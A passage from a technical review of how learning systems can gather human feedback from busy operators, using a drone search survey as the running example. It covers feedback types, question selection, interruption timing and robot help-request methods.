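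Estimating the ratio takes many answers. Even if the calm log-odds were known exactly, fifty answers to this comparison given under a heavy workload would leave a 95% range for the busy b from zero to about half the calm value. Combining different comparisons would help if workload affects all the comparisons in the same way.

If the operator compares strips with the spiral only when busy, we can't tell from those answers whether b is low or the reward difference is small. The loop in the three-pattern example would let us tell, but only if b is the same in both busy comparisons and the operator has no bias. Xing proves that if biases can differ between comparisons, any set of rewards can fit the choices perfectly. A more flexible reward model or more answers of the same kind can't resolve this.

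Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set b separately for each answer. They had a language model estimate the probability D that the person's choice reflected a cognitive bias, and then calculated:

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which b falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, b is 0.95 for an answer with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8. The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, using simulated people who usually preferred the biased answer, by three to one in the main tests. Language models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained with a fixed b. The test did not involve busy people, and its questions had known right answers, which a choice between search patterns may not have.

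Horter and colleagues also object to setting b based on the situation alone, because this discounts good answers that people give in difficult conditions. A workload-based b has this weakness, since an operator may be very busy and still notice at once that a drone has missed a street.

Lowering b can also amplify bias in the answers, because the software in effect divides the log-odds by b to infer a reward difference. If hurried operators accept a highlighted spiral 90% of the time, the software infers that the spiral is better by 2.2 with b = 1, but by 8.8 with b = 0.25. Calm answers to the same question would outweigh the hurried ones and limit the error. If there are no calm answers, it would be safer to leave the hurried ones out.

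Operators can also have good reasons to change their answers under a heavy workload. An operator watching four drones may rightly prefer strips because they are easier to supervise. In that case, the reward model should include workload as a factor in which pattern is better. To distinguish such changes from errors, a company could show operators the same comparison after the drones land, remind them how busy they were, and ask whether they stand by their answer.

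## Which form of feedback asks least of the operator?

The aim is to learn as much as possible for the attention that an answer takes. Low-effort feedback makes sense because hurried answers are less reliable, but it may provide very little information. A thumbs up takes about a second and carries at most one bit of information, while a route that the operator draws from scratch takes much longer but shows many decisions.

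Researchers have measured how well robots learn from feedback more often than how much attention people need to give it. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which people trained robots by giving feedback. They point out that giving feedback can be a secondary task for someone working alongside a robot, but only five of the studies measured people's cognitive load, and only two measured how well people did their main task.

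### Showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, gives the most direct comparison of effort. It divides feedback into four types by how much the person has to look at and how many answers are possible. The table applies these types to a drone flight of 20 steps, with four possible moves at each step.

| Type | What the drone operator does | What the operator has to look at | Possible answers |
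|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Draws a whole route | No recorded flight | About a trillion |
| Categorising | Marks a flight good or bad | One flight | 2 |
| Sorting | Picks the better of two flights | Two flights | 2 |
| Evaluating | Marks which parts of a flight were good | One flight | About a million |

Giving a score is a form of categorising, and stating a preference is a form of sorting. A correction counts as evaluating if the operator changes part of a flight, and as showing if they redraw the whole route.

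Koppol and colleagues tested the four types of feedback on 144 people online. Half taught a simulated lunar lander to touch down between two flags, and half captioned photographs. Everyone answered five questions of each type. In the lander task, showing meant flying the lander with four keys, and evaluating meant using a slider to select the best part of a recorded flight. Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, so the researchers could measure their spare attention.

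Evaluating took the longest in both tasks, and people rated it the hardest and most frustrating. In the lander task, choosing between two flights took longer than marking one good or bad, and people rated it as harder. Showing was unexpectedly easy, given how many answers are possible. Koppol and colleagues suggest this is because people flying the lander don't consider every possible route before they steer.

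The reaction times gave a different ranking. People noticed the pink circle more slowly while flying the lander than while marking a flight good or bad. In the photograph task, they reacted fastest when evaluating, although they rated it the hardest. The researchers suggest that people had more chances to respond to the circle because evaluating took so long.

Noticing the circle is a bit like noticing that a drone has drifted, so for a drone operator the reaction times may matter more than how hard the feedback feels. Based on those times, asking for a thumbs up or down during a flight seems better than asking for a demonstration, even though participants in the lander task liked giving demonstrations best. But the study used only the simplest version of each type of feedback and didn't train a system on the answers, so it provides little evidence about which type teaches a system most for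 the effort.

More detailed ratings may not be much harder to give. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight people rate clips of simulated movement, and their NASA-TLX workload scores suggested that they didn't find it difficult. But some people used certain ratings for only one clip, and ratings used so rarely add little information.

### When a demonstration teaches more than a choice

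In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues describe demonstrations as rich but imprecise, and preferences as better for settling details. They prove that, under their assumptions, software learns most efficiently by collecting demonstrations first and then asking for preferences. In the survey, the operator already draws some routes as part of the job, so the software could use those as its first demonstrations without asking for anything.

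But those routes may not show what the operator wants. The same paper cites research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more cautiously than they do themselves. A drone operator who draws a rough route in a hurry might likewise want the software to improve on it.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that demonstrations were most informative when people chose very reliably, but that comparisons gained an advantage when people chose less reliably. Someone giving a demonstration can do anything, including things that reveal little about their goals. In a comparison, the software picks the options and can leave out uninformative ones. This suggests asking a busy operator to choose between options instead of giving a demonstration.

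*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes letting software select the type of feedback the same way it selects a question, by calculating which is expected to provide the most information. If that calculation doesn't account for the operator's effort, the software could easily request a demonstration at a bad time for the operator.

### Questions that the operator can answer

The calculation comes from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, who applied it to preferences. It gives the expected information gain from a question:

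Information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer if the operator's true preference were known)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When the operator picks one of two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term in the information gain is high when the software can't predict the answer. The second is high when the options are so close that even someone who knew exactly what the operator cares about couldn't predict the answer. The best questions are therefore easy for the operator to answer, but their answers are hard for the software to predict.

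Suppose the software thinks the operator is equally likely to care mostly about thoroughness or mostly about speed. It could ask the operator to choose between:

- strips 24.9 metres apart and strips 25.1 metres apart
- slow, closely spaced strips and a quick spiral that leaves gaps
- a route that is both quick and thorough and a route that is neither.

| Question | A thorough operator picks the first option | A speedy operator picks the first option | H(answer) | Average H if preference were known | Information gain | Volume-removal score |
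|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 or 25.1 metres | 51% | 49% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Close strips or quick spiral | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Good route or bad route | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Only the choice between close strips and a quick spiral is worth asking the operator about. The software can already predict the operator's answer about the good and bad routes. It can't predict the answer about spacing, but the operator can't see the difference, so that answer would be almost random.

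The last column shows an older method, volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should rule out the most possible preferences. Its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the predicted answers. The score doesn't depend on why the answer is uncertain, so the near-tie scores as high as the useful question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical routes would also get the highest possible score. Volume removal still works fairly well in practice because the search usually settles on a more informative question.

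Bıyık and colleagues compared the methods with 15 people in two simulations, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the software learned from those questions.

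The calculation requires an estimate of how reliably the operator answers. If workload lowers the operator's b (the reliability parameter in the preference formula) from 2 to 0.5, the difference in reward between two patterns must be four times as large for the operator to pick the better one equally often. Software that assumes a calm operator will therefore ask a busy one to choose between patterns so similar that they can only guess. Questions during a mission should be about large differences, such as the choice between strips and a spiral, and questions about spacing can wait until afterwards.

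An "about equal" button could also prevent guessing. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when Bıyık and colleagues added one. A real operator might also press it to dismiss the question, so a separate "no time to look" button would help.

The method can also subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain, and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal, but a company would still have to decide how much of the operator's attention one bit of information is worth. The penalty for a question about the drones also changes from minute to minute, so a question rejected now might be worth asking later.

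*CRED* (2026) chooses which behaviours people compare and also designs the environment in which they compare them. In a study with 25 people, the rewards it learned for a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true rewards, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. For the survey, the operator might compare routes on an invented map where the difference is obvious.

### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

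Suppose the operator's hand-drawn routes always stay well away from power lines but sometimes pass close to people on the river bank. The software might infer that distance from people doesn't matter, even though the operator was just concentrating on the power lines. Its first few questions would then be wasted on correcting that mistake.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to avoid this. Their software uses a person's demonstrations to sort the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have almost no effect on the reward. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so the information-gain calculation automatically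 selects questions about them.

The software also displays a message explaining each question. In the survey, the message might read, "I'm unsure how far to stay from people. Please focus on that when comparing these routes."

In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects past obstacles, the targeted questions improved the learned behaviour compared with standard questions. Averaged over 20 versions of the tasks, the improvement was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two poorly taught features.

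Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who compared simulated routes for a robot carrying a mug. Targeting the questions and explaining them each improved what the software learned, and doing both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. People found explained questions easier and reported lower workload, but targeting alone didn't change their workload. For a busy operator, targeting would therefore mainly reduce the number of questions, and explaining them would make each one easier.

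The researchers gave the software the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test whether it could find them by itself. Participants also had no other task. Some disliked concentrating on one feature and wanted to balance all of them. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, explained questions helped at first but later made the results worse, because the answers didn't include information on how to weigh that feature against the others.

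Another risk in the survey is that the software treats the answer to an explained question about distance from people as based only on that distance. If the operator picked the route because it avoided a power line, the software will infer the wrong preference about distance from people.

In the earlier paper *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the same researchers told people which features had been poorly taught and asked them to give new demonstrations by moving a real robot arm. Merker and colleagues compared those people's NASA-TLX scores with those of people who answered explained comparisons. Physical demand averaged 31.7 for demonstrations and 3.8 for comparisons. The averages on the other scales, 22.7 and 20.1, were not significantly different. Comparisons seem to have reduced physical effort, but there is little evidence that they reduced mental effort. The physical savings would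 be much smaller for a drone operator who demonstrates by drawing on a map.

### Clicking or talking

Operators could also say what they think in their own words. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested this with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences about its speed, how close it came and how often it notified them. Each person used three methods:

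| Method | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings on a questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Finished |
| Comparing pairs of settings | 30 min limit | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Commenting freely, by speech or text | 6 min 16 s | Finished |

Free comments had lower average workload than pairwise comparisons on every NASA-TLX scale. They also had lower mental and physical demand than the questionnaire, even though they took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher than for the questionnaire, but Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one person who was exhausted from having just done the comparisons.

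A language model turned the comments into rules for the robot, such as keeping further away when approaching the person's side. Occupational therapists judged the rules safe and a good match for what people had said.

The study is strong evidence against asking people to compare every possible pair, but it doesn't show that a few well-chosen comparisons are worse than speech. Participants took about 44 seconds per comparison. At that rate, the ten comparisons in Merker and colleagues' tasks would take a little over seven minutes, only about a minute longer than the free comments took.

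Several advantages of speech also might not carry over to the drone survey. Clicking was physically tiring for many of these participants, but it isn't for most operators. The participants had nothing else to do while they watched the videos and thought about what to say. The drone operator has to visit a drone every 35 seconds on average, so a six-minute session would take as much time as about ten visits. The comments averaged 73 words, which would take roughly half a minute to say, and the operator couldn't use the radio while speaking.

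A few words volunteered at a convenient moment would be more practical. "Too close to the bridge" takes about two seconds to say and identifies the problem, which a thumbs down would not. The software would still have to infer which drone the operator meant, and it could check its interpretation after the flight.

### Sound, text or colour

Operators are already listening to the radio and watching the map, so a question competes for their attention whether it is spoken or written. Latorella's results with airline pilots favoured a silent message on the screen, but people may not read on-screen text while concentrating on something else.

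*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways for a computer-use agent, software that operates a computer on someone's behalf, to keep a busy person informed. Thirty people did arithmetic while the agent filled in a spreadsheet. After each column, the agent deliberately introduced two errors, which participants could find and fix. Participants lost 12 points for each wrong entry and earned 3 for each correct entry and 1 for each correct sum.

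One version of the agent reported its progress in an ordinary chat window. Another added a small window with written summaries. The full Sidekick system turned the small window from green to yellow, orange and red as the agent ran into problems, and paused the agent at red. It also showed pictures of the agent's work, and replayed recent actions with a spoken summary when the person returned to the spreadsheet.

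| | Chat only | Chat and written summaries | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

People did significantly better on the spreadsheet with Sidekick than with either alternative, and their arithmetic scores didn't differ significantly. Their total score with Sidekick was significantly higher than with written summaries, but its advantage over chat alone could have been due to chance (p = 0.079). The written summaries didn't help, and one participant couldn't do the sums and read the text at the same time.

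Twenty-one participants said the colours made the agent's state clear, but Sidekick added several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the colours. Some participants also found Sidekick distracting, and one wanted only a simple colour cue, on demand.

The agent's messages were about errors in the current task, which participants needed to notice. A feedback question can wait, so a small coloured marker could signal it, and the operator would not have to read anything until they chose to open it. The marker should look different from the drones' warnings, so that the operator never has to check whether a new colour means a question or a low battery.

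The operator also needs a way to answer. They could read a question and reply with a button on the controller, without moving the pointer off the map. A spoken reply would leave both hands free, but the software might mistake part of a radio call for an answer.

### Facial expressions as feedback

Some researchers have tried to avoid questions altogether by learning from people's reactions. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, but nobody asked them to react or told them that software would learn from their faces.

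The six researchers then tried to work out which events were good and bad from the viewers' reactions, without seeing what the objects were. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, they averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57 and was the only one to do significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. The reactions evidently contained some information, but most of the researchers had trouble reading it.

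Cui and colleagues also trained a neural network on the videos. It could rank the events, use live reactions to improve the taxi's driving, and evaluate a robot sorting rubbish, a task it hadn't been trained on. A larger study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used the expressions of 498 people to predict the feedback they were giving by pressing keys.

Faces are still hard to interpret, because a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration, and a reaction can come before or well after the event that caused it. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) found that some people are much more expressive than others, and that some reactions don't match what the robot did. A drone fleet that learned from faces would learn most from its most expressive operators, who may not be the best judges of its behavior.

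### Brain signals as feedback

Brain signals don't depend on how expressive someone is. Electrodes on the scalp can detect an error-related potential, a brief change in the brain's electrical activity when a person makes a mistake or sees one. Poole and Lee (2021) explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that one part of this signal appears about 200 milliseconds after the event, much sooner than anyone could press a button.

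Brain signals don't have to be decoded very accurately to help a robot learn. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), simulated robots trained with signals decoded from 12 people's recordings learned faster in nearly every case than with only an occasional reward for the task, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. But each person had their own decoder. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many earlier systems also need calibrating for each user, which makes them hard to use widely.

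In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used fNIRS, which measures blood flow in the brain with infrared light and which other researchers use to estimate workload. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a simple flying game. The researchers then trained models to predict from the brain signals how well the agent was performing. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

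| Model tested on | Good or poor performance | Good, poor or very bad performance |
|---|---|---|
| People it had learned from | 67% | 46% |
| New people | 44–54% | 26–33% |
| New people, after adding some of their own data | 52–57% | 35–51% |
| Chance | 50% | 33% |

The first row gives averages, and the ranges cover the different tasks. On new people, the models did about as well as guessing. Adding a fifth of the new person's data helped, but usually only a little in the simpler test. Models trained on one person did better, averaging 79% when classifying performance as good or poor, but none worked on anyone else. The signal also arrives 5 to 7 seconds late, and some participants found watching the lander and the flying game boring. Santaniello and colleagues have not yet used the signals to train an agent.

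If a model's readings are right 67% of the time and its errors are independent, about six readings carry as much information as one answer that is right 90% of the time. At 57% accuracy, it takes nearly 40 readings. The readings don't interrupt the operator, so even 40 might be acceptable.

More seriously, the operator may be reacting to something else. Cui and colleagues' viewers watched one agent in an isolated room, whereas a drone operator watches four drones and listens to the radio. The operator might frown about a late rescue boat just as the third drone finishes its spiral, and the software would mark the spiral as bad.

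If only a quarter of the reactions concern the drone that the software links them to, and the rest are random, the 67% accuracy falls to about 54%. Matching one careful answer would then take about 100 readings. But the other reactions probably won't be random. If the operator mostly uses strips over flooded towns, where the radio is busiest and the news is worst, the software will wrongly learn that strips are bad, and more data won't correct the error.

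An eye tracker could show which drone the operator was looking at, although people can look at one thing while thinking about another. It seems safer to use reactions only to choose what to ask about. If the operator frowned during the spiral, the software could show that part of the flight after landing and ask whether anything was wrong. If the frown was about the boat, the operator would only have to answer one unnecessary question.

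## Should the system ask now, at a pause or after the mission?

The question about strips and spirals could reach the operator at once, a minute later or after all four drones have landed. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguishes four ways to time an interruption. For feedback questions, they would work like this:

- Immediate: the question covers the map as soon as it is ready, and the operator has to answer it before returning to the drones.
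- Negotiated: a marker announces the question, and the operator decides when to open it, if at all.
- Mediated: a separate program holds the question until the operator seems less busy.
- Scheduled: questions arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane tested all four on 36 people, mostly students, in a simple video game. Players moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building, and had to bounce each jumper three times to save them. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 people jumped and 80 small matching puzzles interrupted the game. Each puzzle hid the game, which kept running. The mediated version counted the jumpers on screen and tried to hold the puzzles until the count was low. The scheduled version delivered puzzles every 25 seconds.

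| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Quickest response to puzzles, few left undone | Most switching between tasks, most wrong answers to puzzles |
| Negotiated | Most jumpers saved | Slow response to puzzles, more left undone |
| Mediated | Few wasted moves in the game, few puzzles left undone | Jumpers saved not significantly different from the immediate method |
| Scheduled | Least switching between tasks | Fewest jumpers saved, slow response to puzzles, more left undone |

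McFarlane concluded that negotiation, which lets people choose when to handle an interruption, is the best general method unless small delays are critical. It suits feedback questions because a late answer usually does little harm. However, operators who can put questions off will leave some unanswered, and those may come from the hardest parts of the mission.

The scheduled method probably did badly because about seven puzzles arrived together, and players couldn't return to the game until they had finished them all. A batch of seven feedback questions mid-flight could harm the drone survey in the same way, whereas after landing the operator would have no drones to neglect.

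The mediated method was hard to test fairly because puzzles arrived every three or four seconds, and the software could hold only six before it had to interrupt, even at the busiest moments. Mediation might work better in the survey, where feedback questions would be much rarer and the software could drop some of them. The software could also easily combine the two best methods for the game by holding a question until a quiet moment, then showing a marker and letting the operator decide when to answer.

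Seventeen of the 36 participants liked negotiation best, but five liked it least. People tended to perform best with the method they preferred, which is a reason to let each operator choose the method. McFarlane noticed that some players who opened one puzzle felt obliged to clear the whole queue, because the next puzzle appeared as soon as they finished. The system should therefore return a drone operator to the map after each answer instead of showing another question.

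### When to ask and when to wait

The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions from having an answer. It gives a simple rule for timing. The software should ask now only if:

value now − value later > interruption cost now − interruption cost later

The left side is the value lost by waiting, and the right side is how much less the question would disrupt the operator later. The software should ask at all only if the question's value exceeds the disruption it causes.

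Suppose that using the wrong search pattern adds 25 seconds per block, and that the software rates the strips and the spiral as equally likely to be right. Without an answer from the operator, it will choose wrongly half the time. An answer that is right 90% of the time reduces that to 10%, which saves an average of 0.4 × 25 = 10 seconds per block. If the operator is busy and right only 70% of the time, the saving is 0.2 × 25 = 5 seconds.

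We first described this question as affecting only later missions, but it can also affect today's if six blocks remain and the planner can use the answer for them. A calm answer is then worth 60 seconds today. Suppose it is worth another 40 seconds to later missions. If the operator answers after landing and has forgotten a little, that 40 falls to 38.

To estimate the time lost to an interruption, suppose the operator takes 8 seconds to answer. Returning attention to the drones takes another 2 seconds at a calm moment and 6 at a busy one. The chance of missing a problem that takes 200 seconds to fix is 2% when calm and 40% when busy. The expected time lost is then 14 seconds at a calm moment, 94 at a busy one and 8 after landing. All figures in the table are in seconds.

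| When the software asks | Value to later missions | Value today | Interruption cost | Net value for later missions only | Net value including today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, at a calm moment | 40 | 60 | 14 | 26 | 86 |
| Now, at a busy moment | 20 | 30 | 94 | −74 | −44 |
| At a pause 90 seconds later | 40 | 50 | 14 | 26 | 76 |
| After landing | 38 | 0 | 8 | 30 | 30 |

If only later missions can use the answer, the best time to ask is after landing, even if the operator is calm now. Waiting reduces the answer's value by 2 seconds but avoids 6 seconds' worth of disruption. Most feedback questions only help later missions, so they can nearly always wait. However, if the operator forgot enough that the answer's value after landing fell below 34 seconds, it would be better to ask during the calm moment.

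If today's mission can also use the answer, the software should ask at once when the operator is calm and wait for the pause when the operator is busy. Waiting means that one block will go ahead without the answer, but a more careful answer about the other five is worth more than a hurried one about all six.

The closest existing method comes from *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023). The software estimates how much each possible question would improve what the system does next, and asks the best one if its value exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, for example, if a slow car blocks the way, the software could ask whether to slow down or overtake.

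Twenty-two people tried the value-based method and two others, one that asked questions when the software was uncertain and one that asked at random. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from what they wanted by 7.9% with the value-based method, 14.7% with the uncertainty-based method and 11.3% with the random method. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the three methods 5.3, 4.0 and 4.2, respectively, for asking at important decision points.

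The participants had no other job, and the threshold stayed fixed, as if every interruption were equally disruptive. For the drone survey, the software would need to replace the fixed threshold with an estimate of how disruptive a question would be at that moment. Myers and colleagues also assumed that people answer instantly, but they suggest that software could predict valuable questions several steps ahead to give people more time.

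### Waiting for a pause

The system may only have to wait a few seconds for a better moment to ask. Bailey and Iqbal (2008) measured people's pupil size during computer tasks and found that mental workload fell briefly at the boundaries between subtasks, and tended to fall more after larger steps. For the drone operator, a small boundary might come after moving one point on a route, and a larger one after sending a drone off on a new route. The operator has less to remember at the larger boundary, so the resumption lag should be shorter.

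McFarlane's results also support waiting for a lull. Players tended to save more jumpers in the game with whichever method they ranked best for interrupting at easy points.

The mission may still be busy when the operator finishes a task, though. The operator may finish with one drone because another is waiting. Before asking for feedback, the software should therefore check that the operator has just finished a task and that no drone needs help.

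A pause may end before the operator finishes answering. Suppose an operator supervises four drones, each of which flies well for an average of 120 seconds before a problem arises at random. There is a 77% chance that none of them will need help during an 8-second question, but a 37% chance during a 30-second question with two clips to watch. Questions during a pause should therefore be short, and questions with clips should wait until after landing.

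Software can also estimate a person's interruptibility, or how open they are to an interruption, by observing them. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, tested this with 42 people in a mock factory. Participants built wooden structures, with breaks in between, while a mobile robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structure. The robot chose its moment in one of three ways:

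- It waited for a random time.
- It used a model that judged from camera images whether the participant was free, based on things like their posture, where they were looking and the objects near them.
- A hidden person watched the video and told it when to interrupt.

| | Random timing | Camera model | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions that came during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
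| Typical wait for help when the robot arrived during a build | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Typical number of requests ignored | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Participants' rating of the robot's timing and consideration, out of 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Better timing helped the robot and made it seem more considerate, but did not significantly change the number of tasks people completed. Participants seem to have protected their own work by ignoring the robot when they were busy. The camera model was much less selective than the hidden person. Waits for help were shorter with the model than with random timing, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

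Timing may matter more for drone operators than for people doing physical work. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which badly timed interruptions on a screen harmed performance, whereas people doing physical work coped better. They also found that the right moment is partly a matter of opinion. Two people given the same instructions took turns as the hidden controller, and one never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes interrupted just as a participant was finishing.

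### How learning systems decide to request help

Robots that learn by imitation often prompt a person to take control, not just to give a judgement, and the software learns from what the person does. Several algorithms determine when to prompt the person.

An earlier algorithm, SafeDAgger, predicts how much the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's. It requests help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold and returns control to the robot when the difference falls below it. If the difference hovers around the threshold, control passes back and forth. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with two thresholds. The robot requests help when the predicted difference is large, but takes back control only when the actual difference is much smaller.

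They measure the supervisor's burden as:

Burden = L × number of switches + number of supervisor actions

L is the time each switch takes, measured in actions. Suppose a supervisor takes over ten times for two actions each. This requires 20 switches and 20 actions, so if L is 5, the burden is 120. Two takeovers of ten actions each also require 20 actions but only four switches, so the burden is 40.

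In three simulated walking and running tasks with a software supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Its takeovers lasted longer, however, so in two of the tasks it reduced the total burden only if a switch took longer than about four actions in one and eight in the other. With a human supervisor and a real robot folding fabric, LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with 21 switches, compared with 2 of 10 and 53 switches for SafeDAgger. The method assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for help, which a drone can often do by circling, unless its battery is low.

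*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests to decide whether the robot needs help. The first test, for novelty, compares several copies of the robot's control software, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations. If the copies produce conflicting actions, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The second test, for risk, estimates the chance that the robot will fail to complete the task. A familiar situation, such as flying under a bridge, can still be risky if it requires precision.

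The robot requests help if its measure of either novelty or risk exceeds that measure's threshold. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations the robot has met so far exceed it. Since either measure can trigger a request, total requests can exceed the budget. In one experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%.

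Ten people then supervised three simulated robots that were threading rings onto pegs. Between requests, they played a card-matching game.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Robot tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

When participants had to watch the robots and decide when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, even though participants had no card game to play. This is good evidence that well-chosen requests can free a person's attention. But participants had to stop the game as soon as a robot asked, and the game didn't change while it was paused. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a request arrives while another drone is drifting. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary, for example with a lower budget at night, when fewer people are available.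 A drone company could also lower it in gusty weather.

Novelty can be a poor guide to when a robot needs correcting. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, point out that a robot may make mistakes in familiar situations, or keep requesting help with something it has already mastered. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism learns a score for how likely a person would be to step in:

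1. An expert supervises the first one or two runs and corrects the robot.
2. The software gives the expert's own actions a target score of −1. It gives the robot's actions a target of +1 if they differ from the expert's by more than a set tolerance.
3. It carries high scores back to the moments that led up to them, so that the robot can request help before it makes a mistake.
4. The robot requests help when its score is in roughly the top 5% of those from its recent experience.

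As the robot's actions become more like the expert's, fewer of them receive the high target, so the scores fall. In a driving simulator, cars trained this way reached their destination in 82% of tests, compared with 58% for cars trained with ThriftyDAgger, which used about the same amount of expert driving. The expert was always a neural network, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no experiments with real people, who may make mistakes.

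In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) base feedback requests on how well the robot is learning. Their method, SPARQ, requests feedback if performance drops by a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It also sets a minimum gap between requests and limits their total number.

In a simulation of a robot arm picking up a cube, SPARQ used 13.2% of its feedback budget, compared with 26.6% for a method that always asked. Both succeeded every time, while a robot without feedback succeeded 61% of the time. However, a method that asked at random also succeeded every time and used 12.6% of the budget. The experiment shows that the robot could succeed with less feedback, but not that SPARQ chose better moments to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest that the task was too simple for timing to matter much.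 The feedback came from software, so the experiment could not measure whether people tire of answering.

None of these methods models how busy the person is at that moment:

| Method | What triggers a request | Limit on demands | Who gave the help or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | Large predicted difference from the supervisor's action | Fewer, longer takeovers | Mostly software, with a human in the fabric test |
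| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | Budget | People, including 10 in the three-robot study |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | High predicted need for correction | Fewer requests as the robot improves | Software only |
| SPARQ | Learning stalls or gets worse | Budget and minimum gap | Software only |
| Myers and colleagues' method | Value of information above a threshold | Fixed threshold | Software, and 22 people in the driving study |

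For a drone survey, these methods could suggest what to ask, and a separate program could use a workload estimate to decide when to ask. A limit of 25 questions an hour isn't enough by itself, because all 25 could arrive during the same ten minutes of gusts. A minimum gap between questions would spread them out, but some would still arrive while a drone was near a power line.

Other researchers try to make each request easier to handle. In *ASkDAgger* (2025), the robot shows the teacher what it plans to do and how uncertain it is, so the teacher can respond to a plan instead of having to come up with one. But a busy operator might approve a bad plan without looking closely, just as Tegen and colleagues' volunteers could leave the software's guess unchanged.

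*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a person give one demonstration and other software provide most of the rest. This reduced the work of controlling the robot by a factor of nine or ten, but the person still has to watch and step in when a task is about to fail. The method would save a drone operator little effort, because drawing a route takes only a moment and watching takes up most of the shift.

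### Judging a flight after landing

After the mission, the operator has time to watch clips, look closely at gaps and think. But by then the operator may have forgotten something, learned the outcome, or started to see the flight differently.

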